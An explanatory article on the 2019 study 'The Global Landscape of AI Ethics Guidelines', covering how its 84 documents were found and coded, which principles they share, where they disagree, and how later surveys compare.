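# "The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines": the 2019 Study by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena

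## What was the study, and how did it choose its 84 documents?

"The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" is a review of 84 documents in which companies, governments and other organisations set out ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich published it in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 2 September 2019. They found that five principles each appear in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, responsibility, privacy, and non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm). They also found that the organisations disagree about what these principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out.

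Jobin, Ienca and Vayena all worked at the time in ETH Zurich's Health Ethics and Policy Lab. Jobin, whose background is in sociology, economics and information management, is now an assistant professor at the Human-IST Institute, which researches human-centred technology, according to the University of Fribourg's page *Anna Jobin*. Ienca, who studied philosophy and cognitive science before a doctorate in biomedical ethics, has been professor of the ethics of AI and neuroscience in Munich since 2023, according to the Technical University of Munich's page *Prof. Dr. Marcello Ienca*. Vayena is still at ETH Zurich, where she gained a full professorship in bioethics in 2017 and became vice president for knowledge transfer and corporate relations on 1 January 2026, an appointment the ETH Board announced in *Effy Vayena to join the Executive Board of ETH Zurich* (2025).

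### The rush to publish principles

The oldest of the 84 documents, *Principles of robotics*, dates from April 2011 and comes from a British public research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. A preprint of the study, which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) titled *Artificial Intelligence*, includes a dated list of the documents, with three more from 2014 and 2015, six from 2016, 24 from 2017 and 36 from 2018. According to the journal version, 88% of the documents appeared after 2016. That figure is correct only if the eight undated documents on the list were published after 2016, which seems a fair assumption because the journal's references date all eight to 2018 or 2019. In a news agency interview that Naratek reported, Jobin said the guidelines had "sprung up like mushrooms".

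Governments and international bodies appointed committees to write many of the guidelines. These included the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a select committee of the British House of Lords, an advisory council in Singapore, and an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Google and the German software company SAP both published principles in 2018, and professional associations and campaigners such as Amnesty International issued declarations. These groups had largely the same worries: that AI would put people out of work, that hostile actors would misuse it, that it would spread bias, and that nobody would have to answer for its decisions.

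These guidelines are soft law, meaning rules and recommendations that persuade but do not bind, unlike the hard law that legislatures pass. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe by Ienca and Vayena (2020), described soft law's practical influence on decisions as comparable to that of binding regulation. The 2019 article made this comparison only for "certain fields", and the legal study it cited in support concerned policies and codes in medical practice and research. Software companies may not treat a list of principles as doctors treat a clinical guideline, and the article left open whether the guidelines would influence individual practitioners at all.

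Critics also offered a less flattering explanation for companies' enthusiasm for ethics principles. The researcher Ben Wagner described ethics in 2018 as "an escape from regulation", since a firm that publishes principles can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem. Other critics feared that companies would use principles to present social problems as technical ones that engineers could solve on the companies' own terms. Jobin and her co-authors reported both suspicions without endorsing either. A year later, Ienca and Vayena warned more bluntly that self-regulation by private AI companies is at particular risk of serving to bypass mandatory rules, because the companies have a conflict of interest.

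Dozens of organisations with different interests were each writing down what ethical AI requires, but nobody had an overview that showed whether they agreed. To find out, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena first had to decide what counted as a guideline, and then search for them.

### What counted as a guideline

A document had to meet four conditions:

1. It was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers could read.
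2. An institution had issued it, whether public or private.
3. Its title or description referred to AI or to a closely related notion.
4. It expressed a normative ethical stance, which the authors defined as a moral preference for a defined course of action.

The third and fourth conditions were broad. A document could use "algorithms", "machine learning", "predictive analytics" or "automated" instead of "AI", so the corpus, the set of documents under analysis, includes a German government report on automated driving. A document counted as normative if it was presented as a set of principles or guidelines, used prescriptive language, or committed its issuer to certain values. The resulting collection ranges from Google's web page of principles to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long forecast of threats by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere that ends in four recommendations.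 For some of the longer reports, the authors analysed only the relevant part, such as the section of the House of Lords report proposing an "AI Code".

They excluded legislation, official standards, books, journalism, academic articles, blog articles, recordings, and anything written by one person. But the 84 documents include principles that Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games, announced on its company blog, and a framework that AI4People, a European initiative, published in an academic journal.

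### The search

AI ethics guidelines are grey literature, meaning reports, web pages and policy papers that organisations publish outside academic journals and that scholarly databases do not index. There was also no single database of AI guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena therefore did a scoping review, a structured search that maps what has been written on a subject without grading the quality of each source. They adapted their procedure from PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews that is common in health research, and tested it before collecting data.

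Jobin, Ienca and Vayena began with four web pages that listed AI guidelines or policies, which they called linkhubs. One was a list of resources by Paula Boddington, who wrote a book on codes of ethics for AI, and another was a round-up on the roboticist Alan Winfield's blog. The other two belonged to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had also issued one of the guidelines in the corpus. The four pages gave 68 records. Thirty met the conditions for inclusion, and removing three duplicates left 27.

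The authors then searched Google for six phrases. These were "ethical AI", "AI principles" and "AI guidelines", and the same three with "artificial intelligence" spelled out. To reduce the effect of their past searches on the results, they logged out of their accounts, deleted their cookies and history, and browsed in private mode. They opened the first 30 results for each phrase, 180 links in all. Thirty-eight led to eligible documents, but 28 of those were duplicates, which left ten new ones. They found three more by tracing guidelines mentioned in articles that the search had turned up. They then continued to the 200th result for each phrase, which added 1,020 links and yielded 15 documents.

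The third method was citation chaining. The researchers read the full text and reference list of every document they had found, looked up any other guidelines mentioned, and repeated this until they found nothing new, which added 17 documents. Finally, they watched for new publications during the analysis, until 23 April 2019, and added 12, including the European expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April. The total is 27 + 10 + 3 + 15 + 17 + 12 = 84.

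The list in the preprint records how the authors found each document and what kind of organisation issued it, so readers can check which documents came from each step of the search.

| Step | Screened | Documents added | Of these, from companies | Of these, from government agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four linkhubs | 68 records | 27 | 0 | 12 |
| Google results 1 to 30 | 180 links and 28 documents mentioned in them | 13 | 9 | 1 |
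| Google results 31 to 200 | 1,020 links | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Citation chaining | not given | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Monitoring to 23 April 2019 | not given | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 84 | 19 | 18 |

The linkhubs supplied two thirds of the documents from government agencies but none of those from companies, while nine of the 13 documents from the first pages of Google came from companies. If the search had stopped after the linkhubs, the study would have left companies out entirely. Using several methods was clearly the right decision, but the table also suggests that the balance between types of issuer depends a good deal on where one looks and for how long.

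Jobin, Ienca and Vayena acknowledged that a search of grey literature is inevitably harder to repeat and more open to bias than a search of a scholarly database, where the same query returns much the same articles to everyone. Google personalises its results, and clearing cookies does not wholly prevent that. To reduce these problems, they relied on a broad search, with six phrases and 200 results for each.

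### From 84 texts to 11 principles

To count what the documents covered, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena coded them, attaching short labels, or codes, to passages to record what they were about. In the first round, one researcher went through all the documents and labelled every relevant passage, taking the labels from the texts themselves rather than from a list drawn up beforehand. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. The themes in the preprint give an idea of what else the documents covered, including data quality, whistleblowing, certification and taxes.

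Two researchers then sorted the codes into categories and grouped those categories. The codes had come from the documents, but the researchers took the categories for the principles from the existing literature in normative ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what people ought to do. They ended up with 13 categories and merged two of them with others that were close in meaning, which left the study's 11 principles.

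The study grouped related terms under each principle, so a document could count towards a principle without using its name. "Safety", "security", "harm" and "precaution" counted as non-maleficence, a term from moral philosophy. Transparency included "explainability" and "interpretability", which concern whether a person can understand how a system reaches its output, but also "communication" and "disclosure", which a company could achieve with a well-written web page. Comparing a trade union's demands with a bank's code of conduct requires some grouping of this kind, but it makes the totals depend partly on how the researchers interpreted the texts.

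To check consistency, the authors compared their categories with the ethics literature and used reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The particular judgements were those they found in the policy documents.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena acknowledged a common limitation of qualitative work, that another reader might label the same passage differently, and said that two reviewers had coded independently to reduce this risk. But according to their description of the method, one researcher did all the labelling in the first round, and the second joined for the sorting. They did not report how often the two agreed.

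### Who wrote the guidelines, and where

Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions nine, and intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight. Non-profit organisations and professional associations issued seven each, and alliances of companies issued four. A research alliance, a science foundation, a federation of trade unions and a political party issued one each. Four documents had issuers of more than one type, and the authors could not classify another four. Government agencies and intergovernmental or supranational bodies together issued 26 documents, and companies and their alliances issued 23. The authors took this near balance as a sign that the public and private sectors both regard the ethics of AI as their concern.

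These are counts of documents, and some organisations appear more than once. The AI Now Institute, an American research centre, has three reports in the corpus. IBM, Intel and Microsoft have two documents each. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also has two, which are successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

The documents vary in their intended readers as well as their issuers. The largest group, 27, addresses several kinds of reader. Another 24 are for people within the issuing organisation, such as its employees or members. Ten address the public sector and only five the private sector. Three are for developers or designers, one is for researchers and one is for "organisations" in general, while 13 do not specify a readership.

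The documents are distributed much less evenly by country. The United States has 21 and the United Kingdom 13, together more than a third of the total. (The preprint has 20 and 14 because it places the Information Accountability Foundation in the UK rather than the US.) The European Union has 19, six from European bodies and 13 from within member states. That total leaves out the UK, which was still a member in 2019, and includes a charter from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with a wider membership. Japan has four documents. Canada, Iceland, Norway, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia have one each. Another 16 are international, and three have no assigned country.

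None of the documents came from an issuer based in an African or South American country; those continents are represented only through international organisations. "The global south is missing in the landscape," Jobin told Science|Business in *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019). She said that attitudes to AI may differ between cultures, and that regions without published principles risk being ignored once regulations and treaties begin to appear: "We cannot just ask everyone to take it once it's all decided." She cited the University of Montreal's long public consultation on its declaration on responsible AI as a better approach. "The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" also describes a power imbalance in the international debate.

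Some of the gap may come from the search itself. The authors acknowledged that a language bias may have skewed the corpus towards English. All six search phrases were in English, and a guideline available only in Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Chinese could not have qualified. But language probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since English and French are working languages of government in much of Africa and the search found nothing from there either. Science|Business noted that Kenya had begun work on the subject, and that a skew towards rich countries was unsurprising because most AI development was happening there.

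China is also absent, partly because of timing. In May 2019, weeks after Jobin, Ienca and Vayena stopped adding documents, a group of Chinese institutes and companies published the Beijing AI Principles. These came too late for the analysis, as RealKM observed in *Global convergence emerges around five ethical principles for AI*, though they appeared consistent with the study's 11 principles. The OECD adopted its own principles the same month, and in June the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on a non-binding set that drew largely on the OECD's work. The corpus therefore slightly predates the first principles backed by governments on that scale. By mid-September, two weeks after the study was published, Jobin put the number of guidelines at more than 90.

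## What do the guidelines agree on, and where do they part?

No principle appears in all 84 documents. The most common, transparency, appears in 73, and solidarity appears in only six. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena describe a "global convergence emerging" around five principles, by which they mean only that each appears in more than half of the documents.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Examples of terms that counted towards it |
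|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | equality, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, empowerment |
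| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

Five principles each appear in more than half of the documents, and beneficence, the duty to do good, was two documents short of that mark. On average, a document contains about five of the 11 principles, though not necessarily the five most common.

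The counts show how many issuers raised a principle, but not what they wanted done about it. When Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared the passages behind the counts, they found disagreement about all 11 principles. The issuers differed over what a principle means, why it matters, which issues and people it concerns, and how to achieve it.

### Transparency

Transparency, the most popular principle, illustrates all four disagreements, starting with its meaning. Some issuers want AI systems that people can understand and experts can explain, unlike the many machine-learning "black boxes" in which even the designers cannot follow the steps from input to output. Other issuers care more that the organisations behind the systems tell people what happens to their data, stop deploying AI in secret, and keep conflicts of interest out of oversight. Ienca and Vayena drew this distinction in their later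 review for the Council of Europe. They found that governments and non-governmental organisations more often ask for openness about human conduct, while companies tend to reduce transparency to technical explainability.

The issuers also want transparency for different reasons. Most often they present it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Some stress its legal benefits, and others, including Deutsche Telekom and IBM, expect it to build trust. A few, such as the German ethics commission on automated driving, connect it with dialogue, participation or democracy. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena cite one guide, from Britain's Institute of Business Ethics, for all four reasons. The reasons are compatible but can lead to different priorities. A firm that wants its customers' trust may need only a reassuring explanation, but someone trying to prove in court that an algorithm treated them unlawfully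 needs the records.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found that the guidelines call for transparency in four main areas: the use of data, the interaction between people and AI, automated decisions, and the purpose of the data or the system. In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, Ryan and Stahl compiled the detailed advice in 91 guidelines, most of them from the 2019 study's corpus. One of the field-specific demands they cite is the AI Now Institute's call for health care, criminal justice and welfare services to reconsider using black-box systems at all.

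Issuers also disagree on how to achieve transparency. Many want those who develop or deploy AI to disclose more, but they ask for different things. The Greens in the European Parliament wanted source code, and so did the Council of Europe body that wrote a charter on AI in the courts. The Royal College of Physicians in London wanted the evidence behind the use of AI, Sony wanted information about its possible impact, and DeepMind wanted information about investments in it.

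Issuers also differ on how to check a system. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, meaning formal inspections of a system or its records. The private sector proposes most of the technical solutions. One example in the study is layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neural network's output back to the parts of the input that influenced it most. Others prefer oversight, discussion with the public, or making it easier for employees to report wrongdoing.

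This split fits the issuers' interests. Audits give outsiders power over a company, while a company that builds its own explanation tool keeps some control over what outsiders see. But the pattern rests on few documents. Jobin and colleagues cite ten that propose audits, none of them from a company, and six that propose technical solutions. Judging by the issuer types in their preprint, four of those six come from companies or business alliances. The other two come from a German ministry and a French government mission, and the French mission also wanted audits.

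Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. It could publish the source code, let a regulator inspect the system, or tell each rejected applicant the main reason in plain words. All three would count as transparency in the study, but the source code would be of little use to most applicants.

### Responsibility and other principles

Many issuers call for "responsible AI", but few define responsibility. Some want to settle legal liability in advance, for example in contracts, while others focus on remedies afterwards, and still others on the processes that might lead to harm. Other recommendations include acting with integrity, reporting potential harm, making the workforce more diverse, and teaching ethics to science and engineering students.

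The guidelines also differ on who is responsible. Microsoft and Unity Technologies point to developers, the Internet Society to designers, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, to institutions. The Information Technology Industry Council, an industry group, points to industry as a whole. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by an AI system cannot tell from a list of everyone involved whom to complain to, even if all of them might reasonably share responsibility for the system.

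Jobin, Ienca and Vayena report that the guidelines disagree over whether to hold AI accountable in a human-like way or to treat humans as the only ones ultimately responsible. They cite one document for the first view, by the British accounting-software company Sage, and six for the second, including the British research council's 2011 principles and a UNESCO commission's report on robots. Oddly, the list they published with the preprint also includes AI among the intended readers of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's guidelines.

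How guidelines treat justice also depends on who issues them. Private-sector issuers refer to discrimination significantly less often than to fairness or bias, perhaps because discrimination has clearer legal consequences. Public-sector issuers emphasise jobs and democratic or social problems more. Ienca and Vayena found that companies tend to favour technical standards and best practices as remedies, while government agencies prefer public awareness, audits, rights of appeal, and government action.

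Issuers often leave privacy undefined, and some treat it as a value while others treat it as a right. Their proposals for protecting it range from collecting less data to writing new laws. According to Ienca and Vayena, most issuers discuss privacy in general terms without explaining what new problems AI creates for it.

The guidelines are similarly vague about beneficence, especially about who should benefit. Companies tend to mention their customers, while OpenAI's charter refers to humanity and the Montreal declaration to "all sentient creatures". It would be hard to design one system that satisfied all these guidelines, or to prove that any system had failed to satisfy them.

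### Conflicts between principles

The principles could conflict even if everyone agreed on what each one means. The study's main example is the conflict between reducing bias and protecting privacy. An AI system often makes more mistakes about people who are rare in its training data, and the obvious remedy is to collect more data about them. But respect for privacy and autonomy requires giving people more control over their data, including the freedom to withhold it. Under the obvious remedy, the people the system serves worst would have to give up the most information.

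This conflict can occur within a single guideline. In Naratek's *The world is divided over ethical artificial intelligence*, Jobin called it "astonishing how contradictory the documents themselves are in some respects", and gave the same example. Microsoft's guidelines for chatbot developers seem to contain this conflict, since Jobin, Ienca and Vayena cite them both for the importance of good, diverse training data and for the advice to keep data collection to a minimum.

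The two aims are sometimes compatible. A few issuers recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer much about any one person. This eases the conflict, but somebody usually still has to collect the data, and people may not want to provide it.

The guidelines also conflict over whether to avoid all harm or weigh harm against benefit. Some issuers state that AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm. Others accept that some damage may be unavoidable, and ask organisations to assess and reduce the risks. For example, an AI system might help doctors find more cancers overall but miss a few that a doctor would have caught. A strict ban on harm would rule it out, while a comparison of risks and benefits might well favour it.

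The result of weighing risks against benefits depends on whose well-being counts and who does the weighing, so a hospital, an insurer and a patient may each reach a different answer. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found uncertainty about which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. They warned that this uncertainty could undermine attempts to develop a global agenda for ethical AI.

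### How the authors interpreted the pattern

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena also suggested why some principles are more common than others, but did not test these interpretations. They thought transparency might be popular partly because it is useful for other principles. Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi had argued in 2009 that transparency is a condition that can enable or impair ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle in itself. For instance, an organisation that publishes how its system makes decisions makes discrimination easier to detect. This explanation seems plausible, and it would also account for the variety of reasons issuers give for wanting transparency.

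Jobin, Ienca and Vayena also found that non-maleficence appears in about one and a half times as many documents as beneficence. They inferred that issuers worry more about preventing harm than about doing good. Issuers also write more about protecting privacy, dignity and freedom from AI than about using AI to promote them. One possible cause is negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. Another is that issuers may want to keep developers in check as a precaution. The second explanation appears in the journal version but not in the preprint.

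Precaution seems the more likely of the two explanations. Companies already have commercial reasons to make AI useful, so it makes sense for guidelines to focus on what companies might neglect. Part of the gap may also come from how terms were grouped, because "security" and "protection" both counted as non-maleficence and are common words in documents about technology.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena asked whether anyone should promote trust in AI at all. Several issuers of guidelines, mostly from the private sector, want to increase public trust through education and awareness campaigns. IBM argued that AI needs trust to "fulfil its world changing potential". But the French research ethics commission CERNA warned against trusting AI too much, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that nobody should trust it. On this view, trust makes people less watchful and lets the makers of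 AI escape some of their obligations.

Ienca and Vayena later observed that many issuers confuse trust with trustworthiness, and that most do not specify who is supposed to trust whom. A company can make a system more trustworthy by testing it and correcting its faults, or it can increase trust by advertising, without correcting them. Guidelines that only call for more trust do not distinguish between the two.

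Jobin and colleagues were most critical of what the issuers left out. They saw it as a particular problem that so few mention sustainability, given the computing power and energy that AI requires, and they noted that AI might also help protect ecosystems. They said the World Economic Forum had made this point in a separate report but not in its own AI guidelines. In her interview with the news agency Keystone-SDA, which Naratek carried, Jobin asked whether AI can really be ethical if it is not sustainable.

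Solidarity is rarer still, and usually comes up in connection with jobs. Issuers who mention it ask for a strong social safety net or a wider distribution of AI's benefits. "The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" also calls for more attention to humanitarian uses of AI, which Microsoft and the World Health Organization were already pursuing. The study found that few guidelines mention sustainability or solidarity, but whether more of them should is a moral judgement. The case for including sustainability is stronger, because AI uses energy in every field, while a company's code of conduct for its chatbots may have little reason to discuss humanitarian aid.

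### What the authors recommended

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena asked governments, companies and other organisations to seek "procedural convergence" on both the principles and their implementation, but did not recommend a single global list of principles. Procedural convergence means also agreeing on how to make decisions and settle disputes. Jobin told Keystone-SDA, as Naratek reported, that the debate should perhaps focus on such processes instead of producing ever more guidelines, because "ethics is a process, not a checklist".

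Jobin developed the point a little over a year later in *AI reflections in 2020*, where she wrote that a pledge to "human-centred AI" may mean little if nobody specifies who will define it, carry it out, measure it and control it. She added that such details should not distract from the larger question of who decides what counts as ethical AI, and by what process. Her emphasis had shifted from the content of the guidelines to the power of the people writing them.

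Jobin, Ienca and Vayena also wanted to protect moral pluralism, the existence of different reasonable views about what is right. They wrote that global consensus might be desirable, but not if it wipes out cultural and moral differences. They proposed that people from different regions deliberate about their disagreements, with intergovernmental organisations as mediators and everyone affected able to take part. They did not describe how these deliberations would work or what would happen if the participants still disagreed afterwards. In Science Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), Ienca observed that committees had drafted many of the guidelines from general principles rather than from hard data about specific AI systems, and he called for a more evidence-based approach.

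Jobin, Ienca and Vayena considered technical standards necessary but not sufficient for putting principles into practice. They expected research ethics boards, which review studies before they begin, to examine more AI projects at universities. But these boards did not oversee most uses of AI by governments and companies, and would not unless their powers grew considerably.

Finally, they asked policymakers to clarify how the guidelines relate to existing law and to harmonise the two. Ienca and Vayena explained why in more detail, again using transparency as the example. Issuers usually call for transparency without mentioning the rules that already require it, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act in the United States and the articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation on what organisations must tell people about their data. A company reading such a guideline could easily mistake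 a legal duty for a voluntary commitment. Ienca and Vayena also advised legislators to define the principles more clearly before making them binding, and to fill the gaps on sustainability, dignity and solidarity instead of copying them into law.

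## Do the counts show that the world agrees?

Each of the five leading principles appears in more than half of the 84 documents, but fewer than half could still contain all five. For example, if three friends each like a different pair of three dishes, every dish is liked by two of the friends, but nobody likes all three dishes.

### How many documents contain all five?

The published totals do not show that any document contains all five principles. Transparency is missing from 11 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness from 16, non-maleficence and responsibility from 24 each, and privacy from 37. These add up to 112 omissions, enough for every document to lack at least one principle.

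Counting each time a document omits one of the four most common principles gives a total of 75 omissions. Even if every omission were in a different document, 84 − 75 = 9 documents would still contain all four. For any set of principles, the upper limit is the number of documents that contain the rarest one.

| Principles appearing together | Fewest documents possible | Most documents possible |
|---|---|---|
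| Transparency, justice and fairness | 57 | 68 |
| The same, plus non-maleficence | 33 | 60 |
| The same, plus responsibility | 9 | 60 |
| The same, plus privacy | 0 | 47 |

The totals do support the weaker claim that most of the documents contain most of the five principles, though not necessarily the same ones. A document contains 3.7 of the five on average, and at least 47 documents must contain three or more. If only 46 did, they could contribute at most 46 × 5 = 230 to the total of 308, and the other 38 could contribute at most 38 × 2 = 76, which adds up to only 306.

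A table showing which principles appear in which document would settle the matter, but Jobin and colleagues did not publish one. Their three supplementary tables list the documents, the screening rules and the themes.

For each principle, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena cite some of the documents that mention it, and they cite nine documents for all five. These come from Deutsche Telekom, SAP, Microsoft, the Australian government, the Internet Society, the Institute of Business Ethics, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions. The variety of this group gives some support to the study's claim that different types of organisation are converging.

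Between nine and 47 documents contain all five principles. Nine is a minimum because the article cites only some of the documents it counts for each principle (31 of the 47 for privacy, for example). If each principle appeared independently of the others, about 17 documents would contain all five. The real figure is probably higher, since longer documents tend to mention more principles.

### How the categories affect the counts

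A principle's count also depends on how many terms the researchers grouped under it. Justice and fairness covers 16 terms, including equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and "reversibility", while trust and dignity have one each. A guideline that calls for software disabled people can use and another that calls for compensation after a wrongful decision could both count towards justice, although they have no demand in common.

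But the number of terms grouped under a principle explains only part of the ranking. Privacy has only two terms but appears in more documents than freedom and autonomy, which has seven. Responsibility, with four terms, ties with non-maleficence, which has nine. Because privacy covers so few terms, its count is easier to interpret than the much higher one for justice.

Some of the categories also overlap. Jobin and colleagues found that harm in the guidelines mainly means discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm. A warning about biased hiring software could count towards both non-maleficence and justice, so two of the five majorities may partly reflect the same worry.

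The number five depends on using a threshold of one half, which beneficence narrowly missed. A threshold of two thirds would exclude privacy and leave four principles, while a threshold of 40% would add both beneficence and "freedom and autonomy", making seven. There is no natural break in the counts after the fifth principle. They fall by only six between privacy and beneficence, compared with 13 between responsibility and privacy and 14 between trust and sustainability.

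### Repeated issuers and borrowed lists

The 84 documents are also not all independent, because five issuers, among them the AI Now Institute and Microsoft, produced 11 of them. Counting each issuer once would reduce the total to 78 but keep all five principles on the list. Even if all six extra documents mentioned privacy, 41 of the remaining 78 would still do so, or 53%. Beneficence might join the list, since it would need to appear in only 40 of the 78.

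Borrowing between guidelines is harder to correct for. Citation chaining worked because some guidelines mention others, so some drafters had evidently read earlier ones. Ten committees that copy one list are weaker evidence of its merits than ten that arrive at it separately. The difference may matter less in practice, because a government that copies a list has still adopted it.

Counting documents also gives each one the same weight, so the statement by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large economies, counts as much as Unity's blog post. A principle that appears in most of the documents may therefore not have the support of most governments, companies or people.

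Jobin, Ienca and Vayena anticipated part of this criticism. They called the convergence "emerging" and described the disagreements in the same sentence of the abstract. In the preprint, they had used the more cautious word "apparent". But "emerging" implies a change over time, and they counted documents from 2011 to 2019 together without testing whether the later guidelines were more alike than the earlier ones.

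### What later surveys found

Other researchers have counted principles in different collections of guidelines, and their results help show which findings recur and which depend on one team's choices. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019; published in a journal in 2020) compared 22 guidelines that he considered important internationally. He left out most company policies and most documents about a single country. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 documents in 2020 and grouped their contents into eight themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) summarised both sets of results. Four principles are similar enough in all three surveys to compare.

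| Principle | 2019 study (84 documents) | Hagendorff (22) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 68% | 94% |
| Justice or fairness | 81% | 77% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 77% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 77% | 97% |

All four principles appear in a majority of documents in every survey, so their popularity does not depend on one team's categories. But the percentages and the order vary widely. Privacy comes fifth in the 2019 study but ties for first in Hagendorff's. The choice of documents probably explains part of the variation. Fjeld and colleagues excluded guidelines about specific applications, while the 84 documents in the 2019 study include texts on radiology and automated driving.

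The fifth principle, non-maleficence, is harder to compare because Fjeld and colleagues had no general theme for avoiding harm, only one for safety and security, which they found in 81% of documents. They also found a theme of human control of technology in 69% of documents, which has no direct equivalent among the 2019 study's 11 principles.

Fjeld and colleagues also found that documents used the same word for different things. On privacy, a 2018 Chinese white paper accepted that AI could obtain more information about people than they had agreed to share. An Indian government discussion paper called for the public to become aware enough to give meaningful consent.

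Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 guidelines from 37 countries, written in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Team members each read a share of the documents and recorded the principles in them, and one person then reviewed all the results. The team started with a list of principles from earlier studies, added any new one that came up more than ten times and did not fit an existing category, and ended with 17 principles.

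Corrêa and colleagues used different categories from the 2019 study, and the differences change the findings. They combined beneficence with non-maleficence, so their list cannot show whether issuers write more about preventing harm than about doing good. They grouped trustworthiness with safety, and separated diversity and inclusion from justice. Solidarity was on their initial list but not on the final one, which includes children's rights, labour rights, intellectual property and truthfulness.

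Unlike the 2019 study, this survey also looked at change over time. In documents from 2014, the leading principles were fairness, reliability and dignity, and transparency was not among the top ten. Accountability, beneficence and privacy received more attention in 2016, accountability came first in 2017, and transparency led in 2018. The authors suggested that news events might explain some of these shifts. In 2016, for instance, journalists reported that software used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising followed in 2018.

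This looks more like attention moving from one problem to another than steady progress towards a common list. But there is little evidence from the early years, because 129 of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019.

Those dates also make the survey a less independent check on the 2019 study, because it covers much of the same wave of publishing. One of its two main sources was AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which includes Deutsche Telekom's guidelines and the Norwegian data protection authority's report on AI and privacy, both among the 84 documents in the 2019 study. Some of the agreement between the two surveys must come from counting the same texts.

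The larger survey did confirm the geographical imbalance. Europe and North America produced 132 of the 200 documents, Latin America seven and Africa one. The 2019 study had found none from Latin America, and searching in Spanish and Portuguese may have helped the larger survey find some. Corrêa and colleagues argued that the focus on guidelines hides other kinds of activity, and cited research showing that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy. As in the 2019 study, the public and private sectors produced similar shares, with governments and companies each accounting for 24% of the documents.

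Corrêa and colleagues complained that none of the earlier surveys had released its data in a form that would let others replicate the findings. They published their own data, including the principles they found in each document, so anyone can calculate how many of the 200 documents contain a given combination of principles. This is impossible with the material published for the 2019 study.

### Work and the limits of counting themes

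*Governing AI in the World of Work*, the most recent and largest survey, covers 245 guidelines. Daniel Samaan, an economist at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, and co-authors analysed them with the help of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They report that the models sorted the contents into seven clusters of themes, none about work. But when they then used Google's Gemini to look for discussion of work, they found that most of the guidelines raised concerns about it.

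An October 2026 ILO working paper by Samaan and his colleague Jordi Agustí-Panareda draws on this review. More than 60% of the guidelines discuss AI in connection with work, but fewer than 20% mention the ILO or its standards, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026).

The example of work shows how much a survey's results can depend on its categories. The 2019 study covered jobs mainly under justice and solidarity, while Corrêa and colleagues made labour rights a separate principle. When the language models sorted the texts, work did not emerge as a separate theme, but a direct search found it in most of them. Someone who read only the 2019 table could easily conclude that the guidelines contained little about work.

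Agustí-Panareda and Samaan also compared the ILO's ethical foundations with five widely cited AI principles: justice, beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and explicability. The 2019 study's five include responsibility and privacy instead of beneficence and autonomy, and the study counted explicability as transparency.

They found considerable agreement on justice, beneficence and non-maleficence, but for collective bargaining they wrote that "we do not see a clear ethical equivalent in existing AI ethics frameworks", Human Resources Director reported. AI ethics mostly concerns individuals, while labour standards give more weight to workers acting together. For example, a guideline might promise each employee an explanation of an automated decision without giving the workforce any say in whether the employer uses the system.

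As ILO staff, the two authors have an interest in the ILO's standards, and guidelines on medical imaging or school software may have little reason to cite them. Their point about collective rights is more persuasive because it does not depend on whether a document mentions the ILO. It also identifies an omission that many organisations could share and that counting principles would probably miss.

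### Do guidelines change what anyone does?

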